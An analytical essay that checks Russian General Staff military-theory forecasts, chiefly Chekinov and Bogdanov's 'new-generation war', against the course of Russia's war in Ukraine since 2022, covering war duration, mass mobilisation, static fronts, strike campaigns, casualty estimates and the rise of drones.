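# The Russian General Staff Center's forecasts of future war, tested against Ukraine since 2022

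## The Center and what it predicted

The Center for Military-Strategic Studies (TsVSI in Russian, sometimes translated as the Center for Military-Strategic Research) is the research institute of the Russian General Staff. It supplies the General Staff with studies of threats, doctrine, force structure and the likely character of future war. CNA's *The Central Brain of the Russian Armed Forces* (2024) describes the General Staff as both the planning "brains" of the military and its operational-strategic headquarters, so it directs Russia's wars as well as planning them.

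Between 2010 and 2017, two officers linked to the Center, Colonel Sergei Chekinov and Lieutenant General Sergei Bogdanov, published a series of articles on that last subject in *Military Thought* (*Voennaya Mysl*), the Defence Ministry's main journal of military theory. The best known is *The Nature and Content of a New-Generation War* (2013). They used "new-generation war" to mean a short, high-technology war in which information operations prepare the way, precision strikes open the fighting and ground troops finish it.

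The war that began with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 provides a test of these forecasts. Most analysts who have checked them against the war judge Russian military theory as a whole. That theory has many authors outside the Center, so the analysts' conclusions may not apply to the Center itself.

### A research institute inside the General Staff

The Soviet General Staff set up the Center on 26 January 1985 as the Center for Operational-Strategic Research. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then chief of the General Staff, and his deputy Makhmut Gareyev had a large part in creating it. In 1991 it received its present name, a wider brief and a new director, Bogdanov.

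Most of what outsiders know about the Center's early years comes from *The "Brain" of the Russian Army* (Main, 2000), a history assembled from the Russian military press. It reproduces a list of ten of the Center's tasks that the Russian commentator Solov'yev gave in 1997. They include assessing the world military situation, working out nuclear strategy, laying the groundwork for reform of the services, and organising conferences for the minister. None explicitly mentions future war, but another commentator reported that new research groups formed in the later 1990s, under the director V. K. Potemkin, to define "the nature and character of future war".

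The Center also helped write military doctrine. According to Solov'yev, Russia's Defence Council instructed the Center to work out a new doctrine, and Main concludes that the Center's staff played a very important part in drafting both the 1993 and 2000 versions. Main partly infers their role in the 1993 version from an article that a Center department head published in 1992.

Two decades later, little had changed. McDermott (2021), in *Chief of General Staff Gerasimov Takes Over Russia's Academy of Military Sciences*, credits the Center with a crucial role in formulating doctrine, with shaping the scenarios of military exercises, and with research on the means and methods of future warfare. Forecasting is part of the Center's official work. Major General Aleksandr Smolovyi, its head in January 2020, said in an interview for its 35th anniversary that Valery Gerasimov, chief of the General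 Staff since 2012, had assigned it continuous research "to determine the possible nature of military conflicts".

Main thought that outsiders could only guess at the Center's overall influence on policy, and that its published work might be a fraction of what it produces. It is also unclear how independent the Center is. Russian military research answers to a Military Scientific Committee directly under the chief of the General Staff, as Eklund points out in *Vision Impossible* (2015). The think tank CEPA hypothesises that the General Staff's research centers, like the other bodies that feed into Russian strategy, develop their inputs to express views that the president and his close allies have already set. If so, the Center's forecasts partly restate what the leadership believes.

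### How the two authors were tied to it

Bogdanov is on record as the Center's director from 1991 to 1994. At least one forecast he made in office held up well. In the autumn of 1992 he told foreign diplomats in Moscow that local conflicts might replace a world war over the next ten to fifteen years. His first deputy, A. V. Politsyn, was less accurate that same autumn, when he expected small but modern armed forces by about 2000. By 2000 Bogdanov was running a research center for the border guards, so his articles of 2010 to 2017 appeared long after he had left the directorship.

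Chekinov's connection to the Center is less clear. Thomas (2020), in *The Chekinov-Bogdanov Commentaries of 2010-2017*, the fullest English account of the pair's work, calls Chekinov a reserve colonel and gives no post at the Center. The byline of the 2013 article also lists a doctorate in technical sciences. The articles are most safely treated as the work of writers linked to the Center, firmly linked in Bogdanov's case, and not as forecasts the Center issued under its own name.

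The place of publication does give them some weight. Velez-Green (2018), in *Russian Strategists Debate Preemption as Defense Against NATO Surprise Attack*, calls *Military Thought* "essentially the in-house journal" of the General Staff. According to Velez-Green, American intelligence analysts widely accept it as a reliable guide to how senior Russian strategists see the world, though it predicts policy changes less well. Wawrzeniuk and Göransson (2021), who surveyed the literature of 2014 to 2019 in *Visions of Future Warfare in Russian Military Publications*, likewise caution that visions of future war need not change military decisions, because political rivalry, inherited equipment and the arms industry constrain what the leadership can do.

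### Where the ideas came from

Little in the forecasts was new. Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, had already argued that long-range precision weapons would become strategically important. In the 1990s Major General Vladimir Slipchenko developed this idea into a theory of "sixth-generation" warfare, which aims mainly to destroy the enemy's economic potential and is new in keeping people out of the battlespace. He also wrote of non-contact war, fought mainly with long-range strikes, in which ground forces rarely meet. *Russian Forecasts of Future War* (Thomas, 2019) summarises an article by Slipchenko, published posthumously in 2013, in which he predicted a clash of systems that find and strike targets rather than of "masses of forces".

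Chekinov and Bogdanov cited Slipchenko and, as Thomas observes, mostly followed him. Their other main source was the Gulf War of 1991, which they called the first war of a new age. They listed what the Americans had learned from it: technology had cancelled out the advantage of numbers, an electronic operation had run in parallel with the air offensive, satellites had played a special role, and no clear line had divided the two sides.

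In a much-quoted article of February 2013, Gerasimov put the ratio of non-military to military measures in modern conflict at four to one. It is hard to tell who influenced whom, since Velez-Green found the same ideas in *Military Thought* from as early as 2005. But Thomas suspects that the pair later adopted the term "new-type" war because Gerasimov had used it in 2013.

### The war of 2013, phase by phase

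In the 2013 article, Chekinov and Bogdanov follow an attacker, "the aggressor", from preparation to occupation. The first phase lasts for months and involves no open fighting. The attacker conceals its preparations, puts the target country's population and armed forces under information and psychological pressure, and tries to draw in the country's media, religious organisations, public movements and non-governmental organisations. The attacker seeks information superiority, which means knowing more, deciding faster and influencing minds better than the enemy while disrupting the enemy's control systems. Chekinov and Bogdanov stress several times that strategic operations cannot reach their goals without it.

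Large-scale reconnaissance and subversion lead into the military phase, which opens with an electronic attack of up to two days. An aerospace operation of several days follows, with aircraft and missiles striking across the country. The defender must also expect attacks by military robots. The pair wrote that the attacker will most likely send in ground troops only after missiles, aircraft, long-range artillery and weapons "based on new physical principles" have wiped out most defending units, destroyed key industry and the centers of government and military control, and destabilized the state's administration. The troops then deal with any remaining resistance. On these figures, they would cross the border perhaps a week or two after the first electronic attack.

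The pair seem inconsistent about the role of those troops. They thought it "very probable" that the attacker would achieve its political and military goals before deploying ground forces. Yet they also counted overrunning the enemy's territory among the objectives of such a war, and they wrote that an attacker cannot reach its final aims without ground forces. The most natural reading is that strikes decide the war and ground forces then occupy the territory. On that reading, ground forces can matter in a war without contradicting the article, unless they carry the main burden from the first day.

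Most of this happens in what Russian theorists call the initial period of war, the opening phase in which forces already deployed pursue the first strategic aims. Chekinov and Bogdanov wrote a 2012 article about this period, which they expected to be decisive. Thomas traces the Russian preoccupation with it to the Second World War, when the German attack caught the Soviet Union badly prepared.

### The forecast of 2015 and the retreat of 2017

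In October 2015 the pair estimated how long the opening and closing periods of the war would last, but Thomas reports their estimates differently in 2019 and 2020. In the 2020 account, the opening period would last about a month, depending on circumstances, and the closing period would be as short as possible. In the 2019 account, the opening period lasts "at least a month" against a competent enemy, and the closing period "has to" end as soon as possible. A much longer opening period would contradict "about a month" but not "at least a month", and saying that the closing period has to be short sounds more like advice to commanders than a forecast.

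The sequence is close to that of 2013. Electronic warfare comes first, combined with an aerospace operation, cruise missiles launched from land, sea, air and space, and remotely piloted vehicles and robots that strike targets as they find them. The important addition is a single system that combines space, air and ground reconnaissance and allocates targets in real time. Nuclear weapons lose some of their significance because precision weapons can now achieve strategic goals.

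The pair also made far less sober predictions. In 2011 they discussed HAARP, an American programme of research on the upper atmosphere, as a device that could disable ballistic missiles and submarine control systems. In 2013 they listed genetically engineered biological weapons that affect mood. In 2015 they forecast unconventional arms that cause earthquakes, typhoons and sustained downpours, and they also wrote of orbiting battle stations. No army has used any such weapon in Ukraine or anywhere else. These predictions belong in the tally because the same pair made them, sometimes in the same article as their forecasts about robots. Readers who admire the pair's foresight about robots tend to pass over them.

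In their last joint article, in January 2017, the pair dropped the term "new-generation war" without explanation and used "new-type war" instead, twelve times. The new concept gave more weight to non-military means: political pressure, information sabotage, secret services, and stirring up divisions inside a society. They argued that the West had been waging this kind of war against Russia since 1945. But they still held that armed force and violent action were the main content of war, however much other measures had grown in importance. Gerasimov moved in a similar direction. In a 2018 outline of a probable future war, he talked about precision weapons, robots and strikes on economic and state control systems, and hardly touched on the non-military measures that had filled the 2013 article.

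### The claims that Ukraine can test

The table restates these texts as claims that evidence could contradict. Two of the claims come from sources other than Chekinov and Bogdanov. The claim about mass armies appears in a 2019 outline of the Center's research focus, which McDermott reproduces. Gareyev made the claim about continuous fronts in 2017. Chekinov and Bogdanov came closest to it when they remarked on the absence of dividing lines in the Gulf War.

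| Subject | Prediction | Source | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | An opening period of about a month, then a very short closing period | Chekinov and Bogdanov, 2015 | Years of fighting without a decision |
| Information | No strategic success without information superiority; the decisive battles take place in the information environment | Chekinov and Bogdanov, 2013 | Battles that firepower and manpower decide while neither side controls information |
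| Precision strike | Strikes destroy most defending units, command centers and key industry before ground troops enter | Chekinov and Bogdanov, 2013 | A state and an army that keep working under sustained strikes |
| Ground forces | They enter late, against weakened resistance, but final aims require them | Chekinov and Bogdanov, 2013 | Ground forces carrying the main burden from the start |
| Mass armies | Leading states replace massed manpower with the selective use of effective weapons | The Center's research focus, 2019 | Mobilisation and heavy losses of infantry |
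| Continuous fronts | Coherent fronts disappear | Gareyev, 2017 | Long, largely static front lines |
| Combat robots | Robots and remotely piloted vehicles find and strike targets | Chekinov and Bogdanov, 2013 and 2015 | Uncrewed systems that stay marginal |
| Target allocation | One system combines all reconnaissance and assigns targets in real time | Chekinov and Bogdanov, 2015 | Separate systems, and long delays between finding a target and hitting it |
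| Exotic weapons | Arms that cause earthquakes, typhoons and downpours | Chekinov and Bogdanov, 2015 | No such weapon appearing |

The claim about duration is the easiest to test, at least in the version with a figure of "about a month". The claim about information is the hardest, because anyone can explain a failed campaign afterwards by saying that the attacker never had information superiority.

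The claim about mass armies had official backing well before 2019. According to McDermott's *The Brain of the Russian Army*, Russia's 2008 reform abandoned the old system of mass mobilisation in favour of smaller, mobile, better-equipped units. The Center itself had been more cautious. In 1998 Potemkin, then its director, wanted at least 1.2 million troops, and Potemkin's successor, A. F. Klimenko, argued against proposals to cut the forces to as few as 500,000.

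The forecasters did not expect attrition or positional war, and neither appears in the scenarios of 2013 and 2015. Attrition means wearing an enemy down through cumulative losses of people and equipment instead of defeating it by manoeuvre or shock. Positional war is fighting along largely static front lines.

"Robots" and "real time", by contrast, are loose enough to cover several present-day technologies. AI-assisted targeting is software that helps people find, identify or rank targets, with a person still deciding on the strike. Autonomy is a weapon's ability to carry out a function, such as navigation or the last stretch of an attack, without an operator's control. A remotely piloted drone needs neither. In the wider Russian debate of these years, Wawrzeniuk and Göransson found writers who expected artificial intelligence in command systems and weapons, though not as a replacement for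 soldiers. Their finding concerns Russian theory in general, not the Center.

### Whether Ukraine is a fair test

The 2013 scenario assumes throughout that the attacker is a technologically advanced state, modelled on the United States, with overwhelming technical superiority over the defender.

In 2012 Chekinov and Bogdanov based their picture of new-generation war on how the United States and its allies had fought in recent decades. Thomas notes that many of the systems in the 2013 article were in service in America while Russia was still developing them. Velez-Green counts the pair among the strategists who wanted Russia to adopt a doctrine of striking first if a NATO attack seemed imminent, advice that makes sense only if they had in mind a NATO attack on Russia. They also reported that theorists regard one side's overwhelming lead in military technology as a hallmark of new-generation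 wars.

When Russia attacked in February 2022, it had more missiles and aircraft than Ukraine, but its lead was far smaller than the one the United States had over Iraq in 1991. The failure of Russia's plan for a quick victory therefore does not refute the forecasts' claim that a vastly superior attacker would win fast.

The defence has limits, though. The pair wrote about future war in general, and a forecast that holds only when one side is overwhelmingly superior covers few of the wars Russia had to prepare for. By 2015, at least in Thomas's earlier account, they were applying their month-long opening period to a war against a competent enemy, which makes Ukraine much closer to the case they had in mind. Thomas, writing before the invasion, also read the articles as a guide to how Russia itself might go to war, not only as a description of what it feared. On that reading, Russian planners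 were responsible for checking whether their own forces met the two conditions before they attacked.

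## The invasion and the long war as case studies

Russian ground troops crossed the border on the first day of the invasion, 24 February 2022, whereas the sequence Chekinov and Bogdanov had laid out in 2013 put them last. In *The Intellectual Failures Behind Russia's Bungled Invasion*, a 2022 commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Sam Cranny-Evans and Sidharth Kaushal write that the Russian army normally advances only behind heavy artillery fire, but this time there was very little. They add that electronic warfare was weak, that Russia at first used few precision weapons, and that airborne troops and tanks moved in groups too small and scattered to support one another.

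Some analysts blame Russian military theory for the failure of the opening campaign, and others blame political leaders who overrode it. The failure is evidence against the theory if the theory shaped the plan. But if political leaders set it aside, the opening weeks are weak evidence about the forecasts, and the long war that followed is the better test.

### Officers who may have believed in the plan

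Cranny-Evans and Kaushal suggest that Russian officers may have had no objections to the invasion plan, because it resembled what they had been writing about modern war for years. A more common explanation is that nobody dared to tell Putin that the plan rested on false assumptions about Ukraine. Cranny-Evans and Kaushal name theorists including Slipchenko, Gareyev and Gerasimov, but not Chekinov, Bogdanov or the Center. Their criticism therefore concerns Russian theory as a whole, though Chekinov and Bogdanov took much from Slipchenko.

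In their view, these officers made the same two errors. One was to assume that the effects of subversion and military force add together. An open attack can undo years of subversion, because it unites the society and turns sympathetic or indifferent people against the invader. Cranny-Evans and Kaushal think that Russia's security service, the FSB, made this mistake before the war, when its researchers took Ukrainians' dissatisfaction with their government as a guide to how they would behave after an invasion. The two also work on different timescales. A commander can call on artillery at short notice and knows roughly what it will do, but a network of agents takes years to build, the enemy may have turned some of them, and others may decide on the day not to risk their lives.

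The other error was to believe that precision strikes can paralyse a state. Russian theorists drew that lesson from the Gulf War and the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s. Cranny-Evans and Kaushal think the theorists misread these wars, and that the use or threat of overwhelming ground forces ended them while the opponents could still act. By the time Cranny-Evans and Kaushal wrote, Russia had fired over 1,100 standoff munitions (weapons launched from long range) in Ukraine, to little effect.

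That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Cranny-Evans and Kaushal themselves call the opening salvo very limited, and the effects of a massive salvo cannot be inferred from those of a small one. They also accept that the same weapons might have worked better against a state with less territory to absorb them, such as Japan under attack from a comparable Chinese arsenal. They say that such beliefs were conducive to the decisions Russia's leaders made, but do not claim to have shown that the theory produced the plan.

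Dimitri Minic, a researcher at the French institute Ifri, links the theory to the invasion more directly. In *How the Russian Army Changed its Concept of War, 1993-2022*, he argues that the "special military operation", Moscow's official name for the invasion, was never meant to become a high-intensity war and applied a post-Soviet theory about bypassing armed struggle. In a *Le Monde* interview, *The Russian army is influenced by beliefs*, he traces this theory to the early 1990s, when Russian theorists began to argue that non-military and indirect military means could achieve decisive political goals. The means they studied included information warfare, irregular armed groups, special forces and strategic deterrence. In their view, fighting was no longer necessary for success and, if it came at all, would play a limited part at the very end. The theory gained ground in the army from the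 2000s.

Minic bases the thesis on Russian military sources, above all the debate since 1993 over what counts as war. These sources are good evidence of what officers believed and argued about, but only indirect evidence of what the planners of the 2022 invasion had in mind, since a plan can resemble a theory without being based on it.

Chekinov and Bogdanov only partly fit Minic's thesis. Their idea that an attacker could win before sending in ground forces comes close to bypassing armed struggle, but it depended on a devastating series of strikes. Planners who followed their article would have spent the first days on those strikes. Russia instead sent columns straight towards Kyiv, as planners would have done if they expected Ukraine to collapse. If Minic is right, the failure counts more against other Russian theorists than against these two.

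### Leaders who did not call it a war

McDermott and Bartles reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *An Assessment of the Initial Period of War*, drafted in August 2022. They argue that the initial-period concept, on which Russian theorists had spent so much effort, probably played no part in planning the invasion.

McDermott and Bartles base their argument on how Russian theorists classify military conflicts. The theorists rank them by scale, from armed conflict through local and regional war to large-scale war. The concept of the initial period applies only to war, and an army carries out that period through strategic operations, such as an aerospace operation or an operation to destroy critically important targets. A special military operation ranks below war and is a single combined-arms operation that should achieve the political goal directly. Once the leadership had chosen this category,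 the General Staff had no reason to apply the concept. It calls for massed strikes and electronic attacks on air defences and command posts, but these did not take place on the scale the theorists envisaged. McDermott and Bartles therefore blame the top political and military decision-makers rather than the planners. They think Russia would probably have done far better if it had treated Ukraine as an equal opponent and applied the concept in full.

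The weak point in McDermott and Bartles's argument is that the definitions of "special military operation" they rely on were written after the invasion. The term had no accepted meaning in Russian theory before then. Their sources are an open letter that a retired colonel, Vladimir Kvachkov, published on 28 March 2022, and an article by another retired colonel, Viktor Litvinenko, from that July. Both men were writing after the plan had failed. McDermott and Bartles infer from Russia's harsh penalties for criticising the army that Litvinenko's view matches the official one, but the same penalties gave him a reason to deny that the failed operation had been a war.

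Their study also gives evidence that Russian military writing outside the initial-period literature supported the expectation of a short campaign. They quote a 2017 textbook in which Sergey Batyushkin writes that one successful operation may decide a local war, and that such an operation lasts 30 to 60 days, with 10 to 15 days of active fighting. So even if the planners ignored the initial-period concept, they could have drawn the expectation of a short war from other Russian military texts.

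Political misjudgement certainly played a large part. McDermott and Bartles suggest that after Putin published his essay on the nature of Ukraine in July 2021, planners would have found it very hard to propose preparing for a hostile population and a determined army. *The Trap of Advantage*, a July 2026 analysis from Re: Russia, goes further. The plan relied on Ukrainians believing in Russia's strength and giving up, with no fallback and no unified command over the invading forces. According to Re: Russia, the promise of a quick and easy war was more an argument for starting one than an assessment. It was aimed at the military and Putin's inner circle, who risked looking like cowards if they doubted it. On this account, nobody in power was really using a forecast from the Center or anyone else.

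### The warning of 3 February

Three weeks before the invasion, a retired colonel published a far better forecast. Mikhail Khodarenok had served in the General Staff's Main Operational Directorate in the 1990s and then became a defence journalist. His article, *Predictions of Bloodthirsty Political Scientists*, appeared on 3 February 2022 in *Independent Military Review*, a weekly that senior General Staff officers read widely. McDermott summarises it in RUSI's *Did Russia’s General Staff Miss Warnings of a Hard Campaign in Ukraine?*

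Khodarenok wrote that anyone who thought Ukrainians would not defend their government knew practically nothing about the country. He doubted that Russia would control the air, since Ukraine, unlike Russia's opponents in Afghanistan and Chechnya, had an air force and air defences. He expected the West to send arms on the model of American lend-lease in the Second World War, and noted that fighting in big cities favours the weaker side. He was right on all these points. Western aid came to slightly more than $100 billion a year, according to estimates that Re: Russia cites.

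Khodarenok was not alone. Leonid Ivashov, a retired colonel-general, warned in an open letter to Putin dated 28 January that tens of thousands of young men might die on each side. McDermott concludes that if such outsiders could foresee a long campaign, the General Staff must have considered one in its classified work. That is plausible but remains an inference, since neither man took part in the planning and the General Staff has not commented on it. The two warnings do show that Russian officers could predict a hard war from public information, so the forecast of a short one was not the best that anyone in Russia could have made at the time.

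### A month against fifty-seven

A month into the invasion, Russia had lost elite units and was giving up its attack on Kyiv. On the stricter reading of the 2015 forecast, the opening period should have been ending by then. Радио Свобода's *Не менее 227 680 погибших. Новые оценки потерь армии РФ в Украине* (2026), a report from Radio Liberty's Russian service, pointed out that by June 2026 the war had lasted 1,577 days, longer than both the Soviet-German war of 1941–45 and the First World War. By early December it had lasted more than 1,740 days, or 57 months, with no sign of a closing period.

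The theorists were right that the opening period matters a great deal. The first weeks of the invasion largely settled where the two armies would fight, but not who would win. *Russia-Ukraine War in 10 Charts*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that Russia has seized around 75,000 square kilometres since the 2022 invasion, about 12 percent of Ukraine. With Crimea and the parts of the Donbas it took earlier, Russia holds about 120,000. Russia made most of its gains since 2022 in the war's first months. In the four years after its first plan failed, it took only about 9,000 of the 13,000 to 14,000 square kilometres of Donetsk and Luhansk regions that Ukraine still held, according to Re: Russia.

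### The return of the mass army

In its 2019 research outline, the Center expected leading states to give up massed manpower. Russia instead announced a partial mobilisation in the autumn of 2022 and later created more than 70 tank, artillery and infantry regiments. Greg Whisler and Michael Kofman, whom Re: Russia cites, estimate that the resulting force is four times the size of the one that invaded. Infantry attacked in repeated waves behind artillery and glide bombs. Re: Russia estimates that the contract army cost about 2.5 percent of Russia's GDP in 2025.

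Estimates of the losses differ widely, partly because they measure different things. The best-supported number comes from Mediazona's *Russian losses in the war with Ukraine* (2026), a list of names that the independent Russian outlet compiles with the BBC's Russian service and volunteers. This number is a minimum because many deaths never become public.

In November 2026 a leak made a fuller count possible. Two hacker groups, Cyber Partisans and Silent Crow, broke into Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency, and gave journalists its records of nearly every death registered in the country since 2021. Mediazona removed duplicates, which left about 11.7 million deaths from all causes, and judged the data genuine after checking it against its own list of names, the probate register, court rulings and Rosstat's earlier statistics (*Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead*, 2026). The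 hackers' own estimate from the first batch was lower, at up to 450,100 war dead (Zoria, *The BBC has named 285,023 dead Russian soldiers*, 2026).

The larger uncertainty is how many deaths have not yet been registered. Meduza, Mediazona's partner in the project, explains in *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026) that late registrations have become much more common since 2024, so the two outlets had to estimate statistically how many are still to come. That estimate accounts for about 210,000 of their 700,000 deaths.

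CSIS is the main independent source for the number of wounded and for Ukraine's losses. Its latest estimates are in Jones and McCabe's *Russian Blood and Treasure* (2026). The Irish Times' *Troop casualties in Ukraine war top 2 million, study finds* (2026) reported their total for Russia, and Stars and Stripes (2026) reported their total for Ukraine. Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, Feb. 25, 2026* (2026) includes an earlier CSIS estimate of Ukrainian deaths. Ukraine's defence ministry publishes the highest figure for Russian losses, but this is a warring party's count of its enemy's losses, and EconoTimes' *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026) notes that the ministry does not say how many of these soldiers died.

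| What the figure counts | Source | Up to | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian dead, confirmed by name | Mediazona | 6 November 2026 | 286,000 |
| Russian dead, registered | Mediazona and Meduza | End of September 2026 | At least 490,000 |
| Russian dead, including the missing and unregistered | Mediazona and Meduza | End of September 2026 | About 700,000 |
| Russian killed and wounded | CSIS, in The Irish Times | Mid-2026 | 1.4 million |
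| Russian "personnel losses" | Ukraine's defence ministry, in EconoTimes | 1 December 2026 | 1,658,374 |
| Ukrainian casualties | CSIS, in Stars and Stripes | Mid-2026 | About 600,000 |
| Ukrainian dead | CSIS, in Russia Matters | End of 2025 | 100,000 to 140,000 |

These figures are hard to reconcile. If 700,000 Russians have died and 1.4 million have been killed or wounded in total, about one soldier has died for every one who survived a wound, an unusually high proportion of deaths for a modern army. Either the estimate of deaths is too high, or CSIS has missed many of the wounded, or the fighting has become exceptionally lethal. But the dead listed by name are already too many for the small, selective war described in the 2019 outline.

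The forecasters may still have been right that troop numbers would stop deciding wars. CSIS put Russian casualties in the first half of 2026 at over 30,000 a month, more than the roughly 27,000 recruits joining each month. It estimated that Russia was losing nearly eight soldiers for each Ukrainian, up from two to three for most of the war. Russia built a mass army, but by the time it was ready, minefields and drones meant that large breakthroughs would bring extremely heavy losses.

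### A front that hardly moves

Gareyev's 2017 prediction that coherent fronts would disappear has been no more accurate. In the year to 24 February 2026, Russia captured 2,034 square miles (about 5,300 square kilometres), or 0.9 percent of Ukraine, according to Russia Matters, which uses maps from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group. The advance then stopped. Saillofest (2026), in *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an*, calculates from ISW's figures that Russia lost about 300 square kilometres more than it gained between March and November. NV's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026) reported ISW's 1 November judgement that Russian forces had lost the initiative across the theatre as a whole.

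The front moves so little that measurements can disagree even on which side gained ground. For November 2026, Saillofest puts Russia's net gain at under 20 square kilometres. According to Костенко (2026), in a Ukrainian news report titled *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, Ukraine won back 88 square kilometres, and November was the fourth month of the year in which Russia had a net loss of territory. The difference is tiny compared with the 75,000 square kilometres that Russia has seized since 2022.

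The war is still positional, because the Russian army needs months to cross the front. But the front has become deeper and more porous, which gives Gareyev one possible defence. More than a third of the ground that Russia captured in November lay in areas that its soldiers had already infiltrated in earlier months. Re: Russia argues that drones have shifted the decisive fighting to the rear and that the line of contact is "effectively disappearing".

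### Missiles and drones against the cities

After failing to win quickly, Russia began a sustained campaign of long-range strikes. From October 2022 it attacked power stations and the grid as well as military targets, and Ukrainians have since had repeated winter blackouts. The campaign has killed civilians, damaged industry and forced Ukraine to use up scarce air-defence missiles. It was still growing in December 2026, when *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026* (Bern, 2026) reported three daytime strikes in a row and an intensifying effort against Kyiv and other cities.

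Nearly five years of strikes have not caused the collapse that Chekinov and Bogdanov expected. Ukraine's government functions, its army holds the front, and in the first half of 2026 the country mounted a large air campaign of its own against Russian infrastructure.

The two theorists could reply that they had described a concentrated blow lasting days, while Russia spread its missiles over years, which gave Ukraine time to repair, disperse and bring in Western air defences. That reply has some merit, but it leaves them with a much narrower claim, that strikes can paralyse a state if the attacker has enough weapons to do so almost at once, which Russia did not have in 2022.

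The strikes may also be meant to wear Ukraine down slowly. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, in reviews that Re: Russia cites, argued that Moscow wanted to exhaust Ukraine's manpower, its leaders' political support and Western aid until Kyiv signed an imposed agreement. Blackouts could contribute to that even if they never paralyse the state. If so, Russia is using the precision weapons described in the forecasts for attrition.

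### What one war can settle

A single war can refute a general claim about war. Gareyev's prediction about fronts and the Center's prediction about mass armies were unconditional, and a war between two large modern armies contradicts both. Explaining why a plan failed is much harder with only one war, because analysts can compare Russian theory with Russian conduct but cannot observe how the same generals would have acted with different beliefs.

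The claim about a quick victory came with conditions that Russia did not meet. Russia had 3.5 times Ukraine's population and nine times its GDP, but these are advantages in quantity, not technology. Russian planners could have seen the shortfall in advance. The army's new command-and-control system, Sozvezdie-M2, was due in 2019 and then in 2021, and according to Re: Russia its developers never finished it. An army without such a system had little reason to count on information superiority. The unmet conditions are therefore a better defense of the forecast than of anyone who relied on it in 2022. It is not known whether the Center warned the General Staff about them.

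In 2015, Chekinov and Bogdanov forecast about a month of strikes and a very short finish. This closely matches the Gulf War of 1991, in which 38 days of bombing preceded a ground offensive of about 100 hours. They had turned one lopsided war into a model of future war. Russia had a smaller technical lead over Ukraine than the coalition had over Iraq, but Ukraine also differs from Iraq in its size, its foreign support and its people's will to fight. Better Russian technology alone might therefore not have produced the short war they forecast.

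## Drones, AI-assisted targeting and autonomy on the battlefield

Chekinov and Bogdanov forecast weapons much better than they forecast the length of a war. They expected robots and remotely piloted vehicles that strike targets as they find them, and a single system that allocates targets in real time. Drones now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, and software passes targets to guns and drone crews within minutes. But they expected an attacker with such machines to break a defence within days, and in Ukraine the machines have mostly made attacking harder.

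### From scouting to most of the killing

In 2022 both armies used small drones mainly to scout and to correct artillery fire. Volunteers then turned hobby quadcopters into first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target by live video. In early 2023 Nazar Bigun, a Ukrainian physicist, founded a group that eventually made 200 of them a month, which The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes as a significant contribution at the time. A source close to the American company Perennial Autonomy told Janes (2026) that by April 2026 the company had sent Ukraine tens of thousands of one model, the Bumblebee.

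The use of long-range drones also grew. Russia launched about 55,000 one-way attack drones in 2025, roughly five times as many as in 2024, according to Sandboxx's *In 2025 Russia launched five times more drones against Ukraine* (2026). Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) counted about 4,000 drone strikes on Russian territory in 2025 and another 3,400 cases in which air defences intercepted drones. In 2026 Ukraine used far more mid-range drones, which hit supply routes and depots well behind the front. A defence source said Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets, another Perennial Autonomy drone, in three months (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*).

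Ukraine had almost no navy left, but its explosive drone boats helped push Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of the western Black Sea. On land, robots carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, and The Decoder reported that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. Ground robots still matter far less than aircraft.

Total drone production is hard to establish, because officials publish targets more readily than verified output. Russia's draft strategy for unmanned aviation, for example, sets a target of 130,000 aircraft a year by 2030, including both civilian and military models.

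No neutral body has counted how many casualties drones cause. The best outside estimate comes from a Latvian intelligence service. AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026) reports that the service attributed 70 to 80 percent of the killed and injured on both sides to drones. Latvia supports Ukraine but has little to gain from the exact number.

Ukraine's armed forces attributed a higher share to drones in March 2026, 96 percent of 35,351 Russian casualties. According to Al Jazeera's *Russia suffers 'record' soldier casualties as Ukraine ups drone production* (2026), Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister at the time, said that video confirmed every casualty. But a count based on video favours drones over artillery and mines, because drones film their own attacks. Ukrainian units also earn points for confirmed hits and exchange them for equipment, so they have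 a reason to report as many hits as they can.

Ukraine's figures for a longer period fit the Latvian estimate better. ArmyInform, the Ukrainian military's news agency, put Russian casualties from drones at 302,000 between January and late October in *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). Subtracting the yearly losses that Euromaidan Press lists up to 2025 from the defence ministry's running total gives about 380,000 casualties from all causes in those ten months. Drones would then account for roughly four-fifths of the total.

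CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* quotes a similar figure from Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, deputy head of Russia's drone branch, who said that drones carry out up to 80 percent of fire missions. His figure counts missions, which may not hit anyone, and he has an obvious interest in presenting his branch as important.

This dominance is recent. As late as December 2024, the military expert in IStories' *How Russo-Ukrainian War Changed Military Science* (2024) still called artillery the main means of destruction. Casualty numbers also depend on how an army attacks. In Rushton's *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (2026), Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps blames the record Russian losses of autumn 2026 partly on orders to take places by fixed dates, which prevent commanders from calling off failing attacks.

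### Why the front stayed where it was

To break through a defended line, an attacker traditionally gathers tanks, infantry and guns at one point, outnumbers the defender there, and pushes reserves through the gap. This works only if the defender notices too late or cannot respond in time. Cheap drones now watch the front for most of the day, so columns and assembly areas are easy to find, and artillery or attack drones can hit them soon afterwards. The defender can afford to use several drones against one vehicle, or one against a single soldier. Drones help the defender more than the attacker, because the attacker has to leave cover and move while the defender can stay hidden.

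Ukrainian sources cited in 112.ua's *FPV Drones Account for Over 80% of Russian Casualties* say that the "kill zones" in which drones find and attack soldiers and vehicles are now 15 to 20 kilometres deep. Even if attackers take the first position, they therefore have to bring reinforcements and ammunition across that distance under observation.

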